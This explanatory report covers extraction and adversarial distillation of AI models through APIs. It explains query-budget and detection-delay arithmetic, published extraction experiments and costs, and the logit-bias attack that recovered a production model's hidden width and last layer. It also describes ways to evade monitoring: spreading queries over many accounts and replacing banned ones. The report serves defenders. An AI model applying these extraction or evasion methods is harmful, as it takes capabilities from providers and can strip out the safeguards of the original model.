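# How API access and unmonitored query volume expose AI models to extraction

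## What model extraction is and what it needs

Model extraction means copying an AI model, or part of what it can do, by querying it. The copier sends the model a large number of questions, keeps the answers, and trains a second model to answer in a similar way, without ever opening the original model's files. *Model Extraction*, a short explainer from the US research institute RAND, rates the difficulty as low to moderate, with extraction relatively easy where a provider has no access controls or query limits, and harder but still feasible for models with complex outputs.

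Model extraction is possible because of the way companies sell AI. Training a large language model produces billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, that determine how the model turns one piece of text into another. Many leading developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access through an API (application programming interface). A customer's program sends a request, the model runs on the provider's machines, and the provider returns the answer. The customer never receives the weights, but can collect as many examples of the model's output as the provider will sell and use them to train another model.

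*A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) defines extraction formally. The copier can submit any prompt x to a target model M and read the answer M(x), up to a limited number of queries. The copier writes prompts, collects the answers, and trains a student model M′ on the resulting pairs. Training minimises the sum, over all collected prompts, of L(M′(x), M(x)), where L measures how much the two answers differ. The queries pass through the provider's systems, but the provider can't see the training, which happens on the copier's own hardware.

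### Distillation with and without permission

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of another, and for most of its history nobody thought of it as an attack. Techzine's *Distillation is a major issue for AI labs* (2026) traces it to 2006, when Rich Caruana and his team found that a small classifier could learn from the labels a larger one produced. In 2019, researchers at Hugging Face distilled Google's language model BERT into DistilBERT, which was 40 percent smaller and kept 97 percent of the performance. As late as October 2024, OpenAI was encouraging developers to distil its leading models through its API and giving them instructions for doing so. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, notes in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) that developers also distil their own large models to make cheaper versions for customers.

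Adversarial distillation is the same procedure without the developer's permission. OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign* defines it as the systematic and unauthorised use of one model's outputs or reasoning to train, reproduce or improve another. Anthropic's definition, quoted in The Tribune's *Anthropic strengthens defences against distillation attacks against Claude*, is narrower because it also describes the campaigns as covert and industrial in scale. Under OpenAI's definition, a small, open breach of the terms of use could qualify.

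The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, counts distillation as authorised when it takes place inside one company or under a permissive licence (*Issue Brief*, 2026). An authorised distiller may also have access to the teacher's internal activations or full probability distribution, while an adversarial one often has only the outputs. Otherwise the two can look identical to the provider. The Forum points out that every collection method it describes also has benign uses, which makes detection hard.

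The developers' complaint is partly about lost investment and partly about safety. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* uses cyber skills to explain how a student model can pick up a capability without the safeguards that govern its use in the original. But Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic could themselves be accused of training on pirated books and scraped articles.

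### What a copier may be after

People who copy models pursue four different goals, and a defence against one may have no effect on another. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019) worked out most of these distinctions in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, using image classifiers.

The most ambitious goal is to recover the parameters. An exact copy is impossible from answers alone, at least for ReLU networks, a common type. Doubling all the weights that lead into a neuron and halving all the weights that lead out changes the parameters but not the network's behaviour, so both versions give the same answer to every query. The most a copier can get is a functionally equivalent model, one that gives the same answer as the target on every possible input. Jagielski and colleagues managed this for small networks with two layers, given very precise numerical outputs.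 They also proved that for a certain class of networks 3k neurons wide, whose inputs can each take p values, the copier needs on the order of p^k queries. With k = 10 and 8-bit pixels (p = 256), that comes to about 10^24. For language models with billions of parameters, Zhao and colleagues judge complete recovery impractical, although a copier may recover some components.

A less demanding goal is fidelity, which means agreeing with the target on some chosen range of inputs, mistakes included. Accuracy means getting the right answers on a task, whether or not the target does. *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?': Ask 'Why?'* (Jagielski and Papernot, 2020) illustrates the difference with a target that draws a line between red crosses and blue dots but puts a few of them on the wrong side. A high-fidelity copy misplaces the same points, while a high-accuracy copy draws a better line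 and so disagrees with the target exactly where the target errs. Someone who wants to stop paying for the API would prefer the more accurate copy, but someone who wants to rehearse a further attack on the copy needs it to reproduce the target's errors too.

Fidelity also has a ceiling that accuracy lacks, because random choices during training affect the resulting model. When Jagielski and colleagues trained students on a small clothing-image task, using the target's own training set, the students agreed with the target on only about 93 percent of test images. Accuracy is easier to achieve. In another of their experiments, the target was a classifier that its developer had trained on a billion private Instagram images, and the copier had only public images. A student trained on the target's labels reached 64.5 percent accuracy, against 62.5 percent for one trained by the same method on the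 public dataset's own labels.

People who extract large language models usually want to acquire a capability through distillation. The Frontier Model Forum lists mathematical and scientific reasoning, coding and tool use, image handling, and general reasoning as common targets. OpenAI notes that the student can learn from the teacher's answers, its reasoning, or its judgments about which of several answers is better. The student is often already a competent model, and the copier is satisfied if it improves. There is no point at which such a copy is complete, so any estimate of the number of answers required depends on how much improvement one counts as success.

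### Two neighbouring attacks

Someone who breaks into a server and steals the weight files has the model itself, while an extractor gets an approximation without needing to break in. Strong server security therefore protects the files but does not prevent extraction. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) notes that stealing a company's trade secrets used to require intruding on its network, whereas legitimate API access is enough to attempt to clone some of a model's capabilities. In the campaign that OpenAI disrupted in July 2026, the operators did not break any encryption or compromise a database.

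The other related attack is the recovery of training data. Language models memorise some of the text they learn from, and certain prompts can make them reproduce it. Zhao and colleagues classify this as model extraction because the training data is the source of the model's behaviour. A provider judging its exposure is better off treating it separately, because the attacker trains no student model and the whole harm may be one answer that contains a private telephone number. A provider can learn a good deal about copying by counting queries, but much less about leaks of this kind.

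### The conditions

To copy a model's behaviour, someone needs access to its answers, and those answers must carry some information. They need to collect enough answers before the provider steps in, at a price they can pay. They also need suitable prompts and the computing power to train a student model.

Someone copying a model needs its answers, but does not need an account with the provider to get them. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign actors have bought logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts.

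The answers must also be informative, but they don't need much detail. Jagielski and colleagues list what a classifier might return, in increasing order of detail: only the most likely label, the label with a confidence score, scores for the top few labels, scores for all of them, or the raw numbers (logits) behind the scores. More detail generally helps the copier, but *Increasing the Cost of Model Extraction with Calibrated Proof of Work* (2022) reports that the label alone can be enough. A provider that returns less detail increases the number of queries needed to copy the model, but it can't withhold all information because paying customers need useful answers.

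A copier needs some prompts, but having suitable ones mostly just lowers the cost. According to the same work, copiers who already hold data from the target's field need fewer queries. *An Embarrassingly Simple Detector for Model Extraction Attacks* (Liu, Guo and Dong, 2026) describes extraction methods for language models that use ordinary material such as encyclopaedia text and medical questions. A high API price excludes copiers with little money and limits how many queries the others can buy, but a well-funded rival may find even an expensive API cheap compared with the research it replaces.

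Extraction requires computing power, which the provider does not control. The Frontier Model Forum lists computing power and the number of outputs obtained among the factors that determine how capable the student model becomes. Anthropic argues that distillation at scale requires advanced chips, so export controls on chips also limit distillation. Anthropic has long supported those controls, which is a reason to read its argument with some caution.

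The remaining requirement is enough answers, and the provider can influence how many a copier collects before being stopped. Jagielski and Papernot concede that copying for fidelity or accuracy may be impossible to prevent "given enough queries", if the target's answers are accurate. None of the three familiar weaknesses is strictly required. A copier can still collect enough answers without an open API if a reseller or vetted customer passes them on, with a low allowance per account if they hold many accounts, and despite monitoring if the provider reacts late.

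### Comparing the answers obtainable with the answers required

A rough calculation brings these weaknesses together. If a copier runs N accounts, each sends r queries a day, and the provider blocks the activity after T days, the copier obtains

H = N × r × T

answers. Extraction is feasible, so far as the supply of answers goes, when H reaches Q, the number of useful answers the goal requires. The figures in this example are invented.

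| Symbol | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| N | Accounts the copier runs at the same time | 20 |
| r | Queries each account sends per day | 2,000 |
| T | Detection delay: days from the first extraction query to the block | 15 |
| H | Obtainable queries, N × r × T | 600,000 |
| Q | Required queries for the copier's goal | 500,000 |

Here the copier collects 100,000 more answers than it needs. Halving the daily allowance would reduce H to 300,000 and defeat the attempt, provided the copier could not open more accounts. To stop the copier in time, the provider must keep T below Q / (N × r), which is 12.5 days in the example. If the copier ran 60 accounts, that limit would fall to about four days. Blocking the copier on day 15 would not recover the answers it already has.

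The formula assumes a fixed set of accounts, but Anthropic describes networks of fraudulent accounts in which a new account replaces each banned one. T therefore has to measure the time until the actor loses access. A provider that bans every offending account within a day may believe that T equals one, even though the campaign continues for months. The rate r is also rarely constant. The July 2026 campaign against OpenAI began on 1 July at low volume, rose sharply, and ended by 28 July, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI says it disrupted large-scale effort to copy its AI model capabilities*. Multiplying the peak rate by the full four weeks would overstate the total.

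Replies also differ in how useful they are to the copier. A thousand near-identical questions teach the student model little, while a copier who asks mainly about cases where the student is still unsure learns more from each reply. Jagielski and Papernot note that this technique, active learning, carries over to extraction. Providers can also make replies less useful. Google Threat Intelligence Group mentions real-time defences that degrade the student's performance, and *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), a joint advisory from the US agencies NSA, CISA and FBI, recommends subtly changing the responses that suspected distillers receive. The number of useful replies, Q, can therefore differ greatly from the total number of replies, H.

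### Why monitoring is a matter of degree

If a provider has no anomaly detection, T is limited only by how long the copier is willing to continue. A provider with detection can still act too late. In the example above, the software might raise an alert on day 4, but an analyst might not open the case until a week later. If the provider then blocks the copier on day 15, it has already lost the model's behaviour.

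Detection depends as much on whether a provider examines single queries, accounts or groups of accounts as on how quickly it does so. Both Anthropic and Liu et al. stress that a single extraction query usually resembles a normal request. Anthropic's example is a harmless-looking prompt for a data analyst, which becomes suspicious only when variations of it arrive tens of thousands of times across hundreds of coordinated accounts. An extractor who spread 50,000 such prompts evenly over 500 accounts would send only 100 from each, too few for any sensible limit on individual customers to catch.

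Pooling traffic from many accounts gathers the extraction queries in one place but also mixes them with ordinary ones. Liu and colleagues model a window of traffic as a mixture in which a share ρ of the queries are for extraction and the rest are ordinary. The smaller ρ is, the more the window resembles ordinary traffic. The copier in the example sends 40,000 queries a day, so on a service that handles ten million a day, ρ is 0.4 percent. Copiers may also spread a campaign over several providers and cloud platforms, as the NSA, CISA and FBI advisory warns. Each company then sees only a fraction of the activity and may find nothing alarming in its own logs.

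A provider can shorten T by setting its alarms to go off sooner, but this raises the false-positive rate, the share of legitimate requests or accounts that it wrongly flags. Some of the customers it then blocks will be researchers and businesses whose bulk queries look much like a copier's.

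## How many queries a copy takes

How fast a provider must react depends on Q, the number of useful answers a copier needs. In published experiments, Q ranges from a few dozen for a simple classifier to 20 million for an image model whose copier had no images to start from. Q depends partly on the target's size, but also heavily on the copier's goal and the data and models the copier already has.

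### Simple models

In 2016 several cloud companies let customers upload a dataset, trained a classifier on it, and charged for its predictions. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) trained models in their own accounts at two of these services, Amazon and BigML, then rebuilt them using only the prediction interface. At Amazon they needed 650 queries to copy a model that recognised handwritten digits and 1,485 to copy one trained on census records. At BigML they copied two decision trees, using 1,150 queries for one trained on credit data and 4,013 for one trained on a survey about steak. The slowest copy took 35 minutes. Each copy agreed with its target on every input they tested.

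The Amazon models were logistic regressions, and the way these work explains why so few queries were enough. In its two-class form, a logistic regression multiplies each of its d inputs by a weight, adds up the products and a constant β, and turns the total into a probability:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·x + β))

Anyone who sees p can compute ln(p / (1 − p)), which equals w·x + β. Each exact confidence value therefore gives one linear equation in w and β. The model has d weights and one constant, so d + 1 queries are enough to solve for all of them if the copier chooses inputs that give independent equations.

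Take an invented loan model with two inputs, hidden weights of 2 and −1, and a constant of 0.5. Three queries recover it.

| Query (x₁, x₂) | Confidence returned | ln(p / (1 − p)) | What the copier works out |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.6225 | 0.5 | β = 0.5 |
| (1, 0) | 0.9241 | 2.5 | w₁ = 2.5 − 0.5 = 2 |
| (0, 1) | 0.3775 | −0.5 | w₂ = −0.5 − 0.5 = −1 |

The copier can now calculate the answer for (1, 1), which is 0.818, without paying for another query. An exact copy requires precise values. If the service had rounded its answers to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4, the same steps would have given weights of about 1.8 and −0.8, which are close to the originals but not exact.

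Across the two-class datasets Tramèr and colleagues tried, d + 1 averaged 41 queries and was at most 113. The number of queries does not depend on the size of the training set. One model was trained on 48,842 records with 108 inputs each, so copying it took 109 queries. At Google's lowest price at the time, $0.50 per thousand predictions, that would have cost less than ten cents.

A copier can't solve for a neural network's parameters in a single pass of algebra, but can search for parameters that fit the answers. For a small network with 2,225 unknown parameters, 1,112 queries produced a copy that matched the target on 98.2 percent of test inputs, and about ten times as many queries (11,125) raised that to 99.96 percent. When the service returned only labels, some of these attacks needed up to 100 times more queries, though the copies still matched the target on over 99 percent of inputs.

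### Accuracy, fidelity and exact recovery

For larger networks, the number of queries needed varies more with the goal. Jagielski and colleagues recovered two-layer networks almost exactly, using about 150,000 queries for 12,500 parameters and about 1.2 million for 100,000, or roughly 12 per parameter in both cases. The copies agreed with the target on all 10,000 test images for the smaller networks and on 99.98 percent for the largest. The number of queries depended on the number of parameters, not on what the network had learned.

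At the same rate, copying a language model with 8 billion parameters would take about 100 billion queries. That figure is only an illustration, because the method does not carry over to such a model. The method needs raw outputs with 64-bit precision and relies on the network having only two layers. In a deeper network, the copier can't easily tell which layer caused a change in the output, and small errors in the copy of the first layer grow in the next.

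Matching a model's accuracy takes far fewer queries per parameter than recovering its parameters exactly. The same researchers used about 130,000 queries, close to the number needed for their smallest exact recovery, to train a student on a 1,000-class image task where the target had 193 million parameters. The student's top five guesses included the right label 86 percent of the time. With 1.3 million queries, this rose to 94 percent, compared with 97 percent for the target. The student can reach this accuracy without reproducing the target's parameters, so the number of parameters has little effect on how many queries are needed.

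Fidelity is harder to plan for, because beyond some point extra queries stop helping. The 93 percent ceiling that Jagielski and colleagues found was for ordinary test images of clothing. Agreement fell to 67 percent on images altered to fool the classifier and to 60 percent on random noise. A copier who wants to study how the target behaves on strange inputs may therefore find that no practical number of queries is enough.

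The number of queries needed for an accurate copy also depends on which inputs the copier can send. In *Knockoff Nets*, Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested a copier that did not know the target's design, its training data or what its output classes meant. The four targets respectively sorted pictures into 256 kinds of object, 200 bird species, 67 indoor scenes and five grades of diabetic eye disease. The copier sent in general-purpose photographs from public collections and trained on the probabilities the target returned. At most 1 percent of the bird classifier's classes appeared in those collections, and none of the eye-disease model's classes did.

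Orekondy and colleagues report that students trained on these mismatched images still performed well. The researchers also made what they call a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis service for $30. The students may have performed well partly because they and their targets began from networks already trained on a large public image collection. A later survey, *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021), cites follow-up work in which the method performed well provided that both started from such networks. The technique remains a standard test. For example, *Model Stealing Through the Lens of Model Multiplicity* (2026) uses it as one of its two attacks.

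Copiers who have no suitable images can generate artificial ones, but these are much less informative. According to *Efficient Defense Against Model Stealing Attacks on Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023), methods that use them take millions of queries, while Knockoff Nets takes thousands.

### The copier's own data

These results leave open whether a good copy comes from clever queries or from good data. To separate the two, Shafran, Shumailov and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Labeling Oracles*, measured how much the copier's success depended on having in-distribution data, meaning data from the same source as the target's training data.

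The researchers copied two models. One sorted small photographs into ten classes with 95.5 percent accuracy. The other was a version of BERT that judged how two sentences relate, with 83.6 percent accuracy. The simplest copier had a random share of the target model's training inputs, without labels, and queried only those. Others added different material, such as photographs of house numbers, encyclopaedia sentences or random noise, until they had as many queries as the training set had examples.

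| Share of training inputs the copier held | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percent | 79.2 | 77.9 |
| 50 percent | 92.1 | 81.9 |
| Target model | 95.5 | 83.6 |

Extra queries from other sources mainly helped copiers who had little of the right data. They improved the result by up to 50 percent for a copier with 1 percent of the photographs, but by at most 1.4 percent for one with half of them. A copier with no photographs could do well using artificial images, but only with a budget of 20 million queries, because few possible inputs are useful. The researchers estimate that about one random image in ten million falls in the region that the photograph classifier was built for.

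The researchers then altered the target models to give plausible but false answers to unfamiliar inputs. Copiers who relied on unrelated material lost most of their advantage, and some did worse than if they had sent no extra queries. The effect was weaker on the language task because encyclopaedia sentences, and even jumbled words, were similar enough to the real inputs to get unaltered answers.

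A large collection of relevant inputs can replace thousands of queries. Jagielski and colleagues used the same photographs as Shafran and colleagues, but their copy reached 88 percent with only 250 labels from the target. Shafran and colleagues report 79 percent with 5,000 images, or 10 percent of the training set. The training methods differ, so the gap has more than one cause, but Jagielski's copy also trained on the other 49,750 photographs without labels. When it trained on the 250 labeled photographs alone, it reached only 53 percent.

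Shafran and colleagues conclude that people often exaggerate the practical threat. Student models learned about as well from the dataset's own labels as from the target's, so a copier could get labels elsewhere. Paying people to label all 60,000 photographs would cost about $2,400. A copier who needs 20 million queries saves money only if each costs less than $0.00012, and Google's minimum price in 2016 was four times that. A copier who holds 3,000 of the photographs could pay up to $0.80 per answer and still break even, but would get a weaker model.

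The cost argument is strong when a label is a single word that anyone can supply. Shafran and colleagues accept that it is weaker for medical images, which an expert has to label. It is weaker still for language models, where the equivalent of a label may be a page of working code or a long legal analysis, and paying a specialist to write one costs far more than an API call.

The finding about data matters more to a provider. If a service's inputs are public, such as everyday photographs, product reviews or exam questions, a copier can gather them for free, and the provider should use the low end of any published range for Q. The queries will also look natural, since the service was built for such inputs. A provider whose model reads a factory's private sensor records can assume a higher Q against outsiders, but not against a customer who holds the same kind of records. General-purpose language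 models belong with the public cases. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) assembled their extraction prompts from twelve existing datasets of conversations, mathematics, science questions and general knowledge.

### Language models

Early attempts to copy chatbots suggested that a model gains little from training on a modest number of a chatbot's answers. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers, using 0.3 million to 150 million tokens (word fragments). The trained models picked up ChatGPT's style and persona and followed instructions better, but they improved much less on factual accuracy, coding and problem solving. Human raters had trouble seeing this gap, which may explain why earlier imitators thought their copies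 were good.

In early 2025, the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported in *DeepSeek-R1* that it had fine-tuned six smaller open models on about 800,000 samples produced with its reasoning model R1. About 600,000 were reasoning problems with the intermediate steps written out, and the rest covered tasks such as writing and factual questions. The fine-tuned model with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6 percent on AIME 2024, a difficult American school mathematics competition. The same base model scored 47 percent when DeepSeek instead trained it by trial and error (reinforcement learning), without R1's answers.

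Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) used far fewer examples in *s1*. They trained another 32-billion-parameter model on 1,000 questions, each with a reasoning trace from one of Google's Gemini models. The model solved 8 of the 30 problems in AIME 2024 before training and 15 afterwards, or 17 with a technique that makes it reason for longer before answering.

The researchers gathered reasoning traces for about 59,000 questions before selecting the 1,000 examples for quality, difficulty and variety. A model trained on the selected examples solved 15 problems, compared with 11 for one trained on 1,000 random examples and 16 for one trained on all 59,000. The selected examples worked about as well as the full set, but a provider watching its traffic would still have seen tens of thousands of requests. A copier who could recognise good questions in advance would need fewer.

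Since 2023, the students had become much stronger before they saw any of the teacher's answers, and those answers now included long worked reasoning instead of short replies. It is hard to say how much each change contributed, because no experiment described here varies one while holding the other fixed. Gudibande and colleagues had argued that the base model mattered most. In their view, a developer with a powerful base model has a lasting advantage over rivals with weaker ones, but a rival with an equally good base model can easily mimic its behaviour. The later results are compatible with that view, since capable open models had by then become available to anyone.

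None of these experiments gives a general value of Q for a language model. The 2023 work used models that are now weak and did not test long reasoning traces, so providers can't take reassurance from it today. DeepSeek was distilling its own model with full access and had no reason to look for the smallest sufficient dataset. It also discarded incorrect answers, so it generated more than the 800,000 examples it kept. The s1 result covers a few technical benchmarks, and its thousand examples may mostly have taught the student to use knowledge it already had. They would not transfer the teacher's knowledge of, say, tax law. Both 2025 teachers also exposed their reasoning, which many providers now hide or summarise.

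In *Let Them Steal*, Dai and Dong (2026) tested extraction with narrower targets and smaller budgets. They used between 100 and 2,000 queries to copy OpenAI's gpt-4.1 in medicine, finance and law, with a student model of 8 billion parameters. A defence that led the copier towards true but useless facts lowered the student's agreement with gpt-4.1 on standard test questions by 6.2 percent on average. Wasting part of the budget made the students worse, which suggests that even these small budgets transfer something, but the effect is modest.

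Agreement alone can also mislead, because a competent 8-billion-parameter model will answer many exam questions the same way as gpt-4.1 before the first query. Dai and Dong therefore define success as a gain in the student's score, from before extraction to after, that exceeds a chosen threshold. A provider can likewise define Q as the smallest number of answers that produces a gain large enough to matter commercially or for safety.

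### Putting figures on Q

To estimate Q, a provider therefore has to specify the copier's goal, the likely student model and the data the copier probably holds. If the goal is exact recovery of a simple model, the provider can count parameters. If the goal is accuracy, it can start from the number of labelled examples its own training needed and assume that a copier with similar inputs will need a tenth to a half of that for a useful copy. For a language model, it has to choose a capability first, because a thousand answers may be plenty for copying one skill but far too few for another. The benchmark by Liu, Zhao and colleagues uses budgets of 100 to 10,000 queries, a reasonable range for a first trial on a narrow task.

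The size of Q determines how much time the provider has to stop a copier. The invented copier from the previous section, which sends 40,000 queries a day across 20 accounts, would collect 1,000 answers in 36 minutes and 59,000 in a day and a half. It would need 20 days to collect 800,000 and more than 16 months to collect 20 million. Blocking it on day 15 would prevent only the two larger collections.

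Cost rarely prevents extraction. The table uses Google's 2016 minimum price of $0.50 per thousand classifier queries. List prices for language models vary widely and change often, so the table uses a round $10 per million output tokens, with 500 tokens for an ordinary answer and 5,000 for one with reasoning. A provider can substitute its own rates and add the cost of input tokens. All costs and token counts are calculated from these assumptions.

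| Goal | Evidence | Order of magnitude of Q | Cost of the answers (arithmetic) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact parameters of a two-class linear model | Tramèr and colleagues: 41 queries on average | 10 to 100 | About $0.02 |
| Near-exact copy of a network with 2,225 parameters | Tramèr and colleagues: 11,125 | 10,000 | About $6 |
| Functional equivalence, two layers, 12,500 to 100,000 parameters | Jagielski and colleagues: 150,000 to 1.2 million | 100,000 to 1 million | $75 to $600 |
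| Accuracy on a ten-class image task, with similar images in hand | Jagielski and colleagues: 250 to 4,000; Shafran and colleagues: 5,000 to 25,000 | 100 to 10,000 | $0.13 to $13 |
| Accuracy on the same task, with no images | Shafran and colleagues: 20 million | 10 million | $10,000 |
| Question answering in one professional field | Dai and Dong: 100 to 2,000 tested, modest effect | 100 to 1,000 or more | $0.50 to $10 (50,000 to 1 million tokens) |
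| Competition mathematics, with a strong student | s1: 1,000 kept from about 59,000 | 1,000 useful answers, up to 100,000 collected | $50 for those kept, about $3,000 for all (5 million and 295 million tokens) |
| Reasoning across many subjects | DeepSeek: about 800,000 | 1 million | About $31,000 (3.1 billion tokens: 600,000 answers with reasoning, 200,000 ordinary ones) |
| Exact parameters of a large language model | No practical method | Not known | Not known |

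## What each answer gives away

The number of answers a copier needs also depends on what the API returns. Collecting a thousand labels takes as many queries as collecting a thousand pages of worked reasoning, but a student model can learn far more from the reasoning. Customers often want the fuller answers too. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Haghifam and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a contest between a teacher model that has to stay useful and a student model that adapts by giving more weight to the most valuable examples. A provider therefore has to consider what a student could learn from each kind of output and which customers would miss it.

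### Labels and confidence scores

A classifier reveals the least when it returns only a label, such as "wolf" for a photograph. With ten possible classes, a label carries at most 3.3 bits of information (the base-2 logarithm of ten), and with a thousand classes, at most about 10 bits. Each label tells the student model which side of a boundary one input falls on. A label is enough for applications such as spam filters and photo albums.

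A confidence score also shows how close the input is to the boundary between labels. Suppose the service returns wolf 55 percent, husky 43 percent and cat 2 percent. The student learns that this animal nearly counted as a husky and looks little like a cat. It might otherwise need several labelled photographs to learn that.

A bank or hospital needs some measure of a model's confidence so that it can send doubtful cases to a person. Often it only needs to know whether the score passes a threshold, so a provider can return "high" or "low", or a rounded percentage, with little loss to most of these customers. Rounding prevents someone copying a simple model from solving exactly for its weights, but it doesn't stop them from training a student model on the answers.

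### Log-probabilities

A language model writes one token at a time, and before each token it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Given the words "The capital of Australia is", a model might assign 0.90 to "Canberra" and 0.07 to "Sydney", or log-probabilities of −0.11 and −2.66. The text of the answer shows only "Canberra", but someone who also receives the log-probabilities can see that "Sydney" was second and how much less likely it was. A student model trained on these numbers can match the teacher model's probabilities as well as its choices, at every position in the answer.

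Fewer customers need log-probabilities than need text. Developers use them to flag answers the model was unsure about, or to turn a chat model into a classifier by comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no". Researchers use them to study how models behave. Until 2024 several providers returned them without much concern, but they turned out to reveal something about how the model was built as well as how it behaved.

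### How output scores revealed a hidden layer

In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) recovered one layer of commercial language models through the ordinary API. They got OpenAI's approval before extracting any weights from its models, and they deleted the data afterwards.

The method relies on the shape of the last layer. After processing a prompt, a language model has a list of h numbers, called its hidden state, where h is the model's width. The last layer multiplies this list by a table of weights, W, to produce one score (logit) for each of the l tokens in the vocabulary. The vocabulary is usually much larger than the width. Meta's first LLaMA models had a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and widths between 4,096 and 8,192, so the smallest computed 32,000 scores for every prompt from only 4,096 numbers.

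A hypothetical model with a width of 2 and a four-token vocabulary shows the effect. Its last layer sets the score of token A to the first hidden number, B to the second, C to their sum, and D to twice the first minus the second.

| Prompt | Hidden state (not visible) | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (1, 2) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 0 |
| 2 | (3, 1) | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | (5, 5) | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 |

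The third row of scores is twice the first row plus the second, so it adds nothing new. Any further prompt will also produce a row that is a combination of the first two. The rank is the number of independent rows. Here it is 2, the same as the hidden width, so an observer can find the hidden width from the scores alone. In general, the rank can't exceed the hidden width h, and it reaches h once the prompts are numerous and varied enough.

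Real scores contain rounding errors, so no row is an exact combination of the others. The researchers instead looked for the point after which only error-sized differences remained. On Pythia-1.4B, an open model with a width of 2,048, the number of significant directions grew with each answer until it reached 2,048 and then stopped. Their estimate was within one of the true width for five of the six open models they tried. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, they found 757 instead of 768 and traced the difference to the model effectively using only 757 of its dimensions.

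No commercial API the researchers knew of returned the model's score for every possible token. OpenAI's and Google's APIs returned the log-probabilities of the few most likely tokens and let customers raise or lower the chances of chosen tokens, a setting known as logit bias. Together, these two features exposed enough to reconstruct the full set of scores, though each was fairly harmless alone.

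| OpenAI model | Width | Cost of finding the width | Cost of the whole last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld at OpenAI's request | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five widths were correct. The researchers extracted the whole layer only for ada and babbage, and did not extract the others, to protect their weights. The attack was cheap but took up to 2 million queries to find ada's width and up to 40 million for each of the gpt-3.5 models. An attacker sending 40,000 queries a day would need almost three years to send 40 million.

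Carlini and his colleagues couldn't recover the layer's exact weights because, as in ReLU networks, different weights can give identical answers. Multiplying W by a suitable matrix and the hidden states by its inverse leaves every score the same. They also didn't recover any of the layers below, which hold most of the parameters. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, the last layer has about 131 million weights (32,000 times 4,096), less than 2 percent of the total. The researchers saw no obvious way to recover deeper layers and no immediate practical use for the last layer, which can't answer questions on its own.

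The result mattered because developers had kept even the width of their models secret, and width is a clue to overall size. It was also the first time anyone had extracted precise information about the parameters of a deployed transformer, the type of network behind modern language models. The researchers say in a post, also titled *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, that they found the method in 2020. Another team independently discovered the same weakness around the time the researchers published.

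### How the providers changed their APIs

OpenAI and Google changed their APIs after the researchers warned them. A provider could have removed logit bias, replaced it with a list of forbidden tokens, added noise to the scores, or refused requests that combined logit bias with log-probabilities. Carlini and colleagues point out that each option makes the API less useful to legitimate users, some of whom rely on logit bias to constrain a model's output.

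OpenAI stopped logit bias from changing the log-probabilities it returned, though the setting still influenced which tokens the model wrote. Users on its developer forum noticed the change in early March 2024. In the thread *Logit_bias does not work now*, one user who had relied on the old behaviour to read the probabilities of a few chosen tokens asked for a workaround. According to another thread, *Does logit_bias remove tokens from top_logprobs?*, customers could by then see the top 20 log-probabilities instead of the top five. OpenAI thus closed the leak without returning fewer log-probabilities. It still offers logit bias, with settings from −100, which usually blocks a token, to 100, which almost always forces it.

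The change made the attack more expensive but may not have made it impossible. Carlini and his colleagues had also developed variants that used no log-probabilities, the best of which needed about 15 times as many queries for each score. Log-probabilities can also still reveal small engineering details. Zhang, Rando and colleagues found in *Extracting Model Precision from 20 Logprobs* that 20 of them from a single call are enough to tell which number format a model uses internally. For example, they could tell that GPT-4 used a 32-bit format for its scores and GPT-4o used a 16-bit one. A competitor may find that interesting, but it is far from enough to copy the model.

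An earlier restriction probably matters more for distillation. In 2023, OpenAI's API stopped returning log-probabilities for the text in a customer's prompt. A copier could have used these to have the teacher model score every token a student model wrote. Lu (2025), in *On-Policy Distillation*, recommends this token-by-token feedback as a far more efficient use of computing power. Developers can still get it from their own models or open ones, but an outsider who receives log-probabilities only for text the teacher wrote can't get it directly.

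### Text, tool calls and grades

Nearly every customer of a language model pays for text, so text is the one output a provider can't withhold. A student model learns from it by predicting the teacher's answer token by token, so a 500-token answer gives it 500 predictions to learn from. It picks up style and format first, then facts and methods if the examples cover them well. The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* carries a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. The documents describe researchers using American models to answer questions, write code and solve hard problems, then training smaller domestic models on the results. Reuters adds that this process can preserve selected skills in a cheaper system but can't reproduce everything a leading model can do.

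A tool call is a model's request for another program to do something, such as search the web, query a database or run code. A record of a whole task shows which tools the model chose, what requests it sent, what came back and what it tried next. A student model can learn from this how to complete a long task, including how to recover when a step fails. The Frontier Model Forum describes copiers who seek this complete task-solving behaviour as well as the reasoning behind it.

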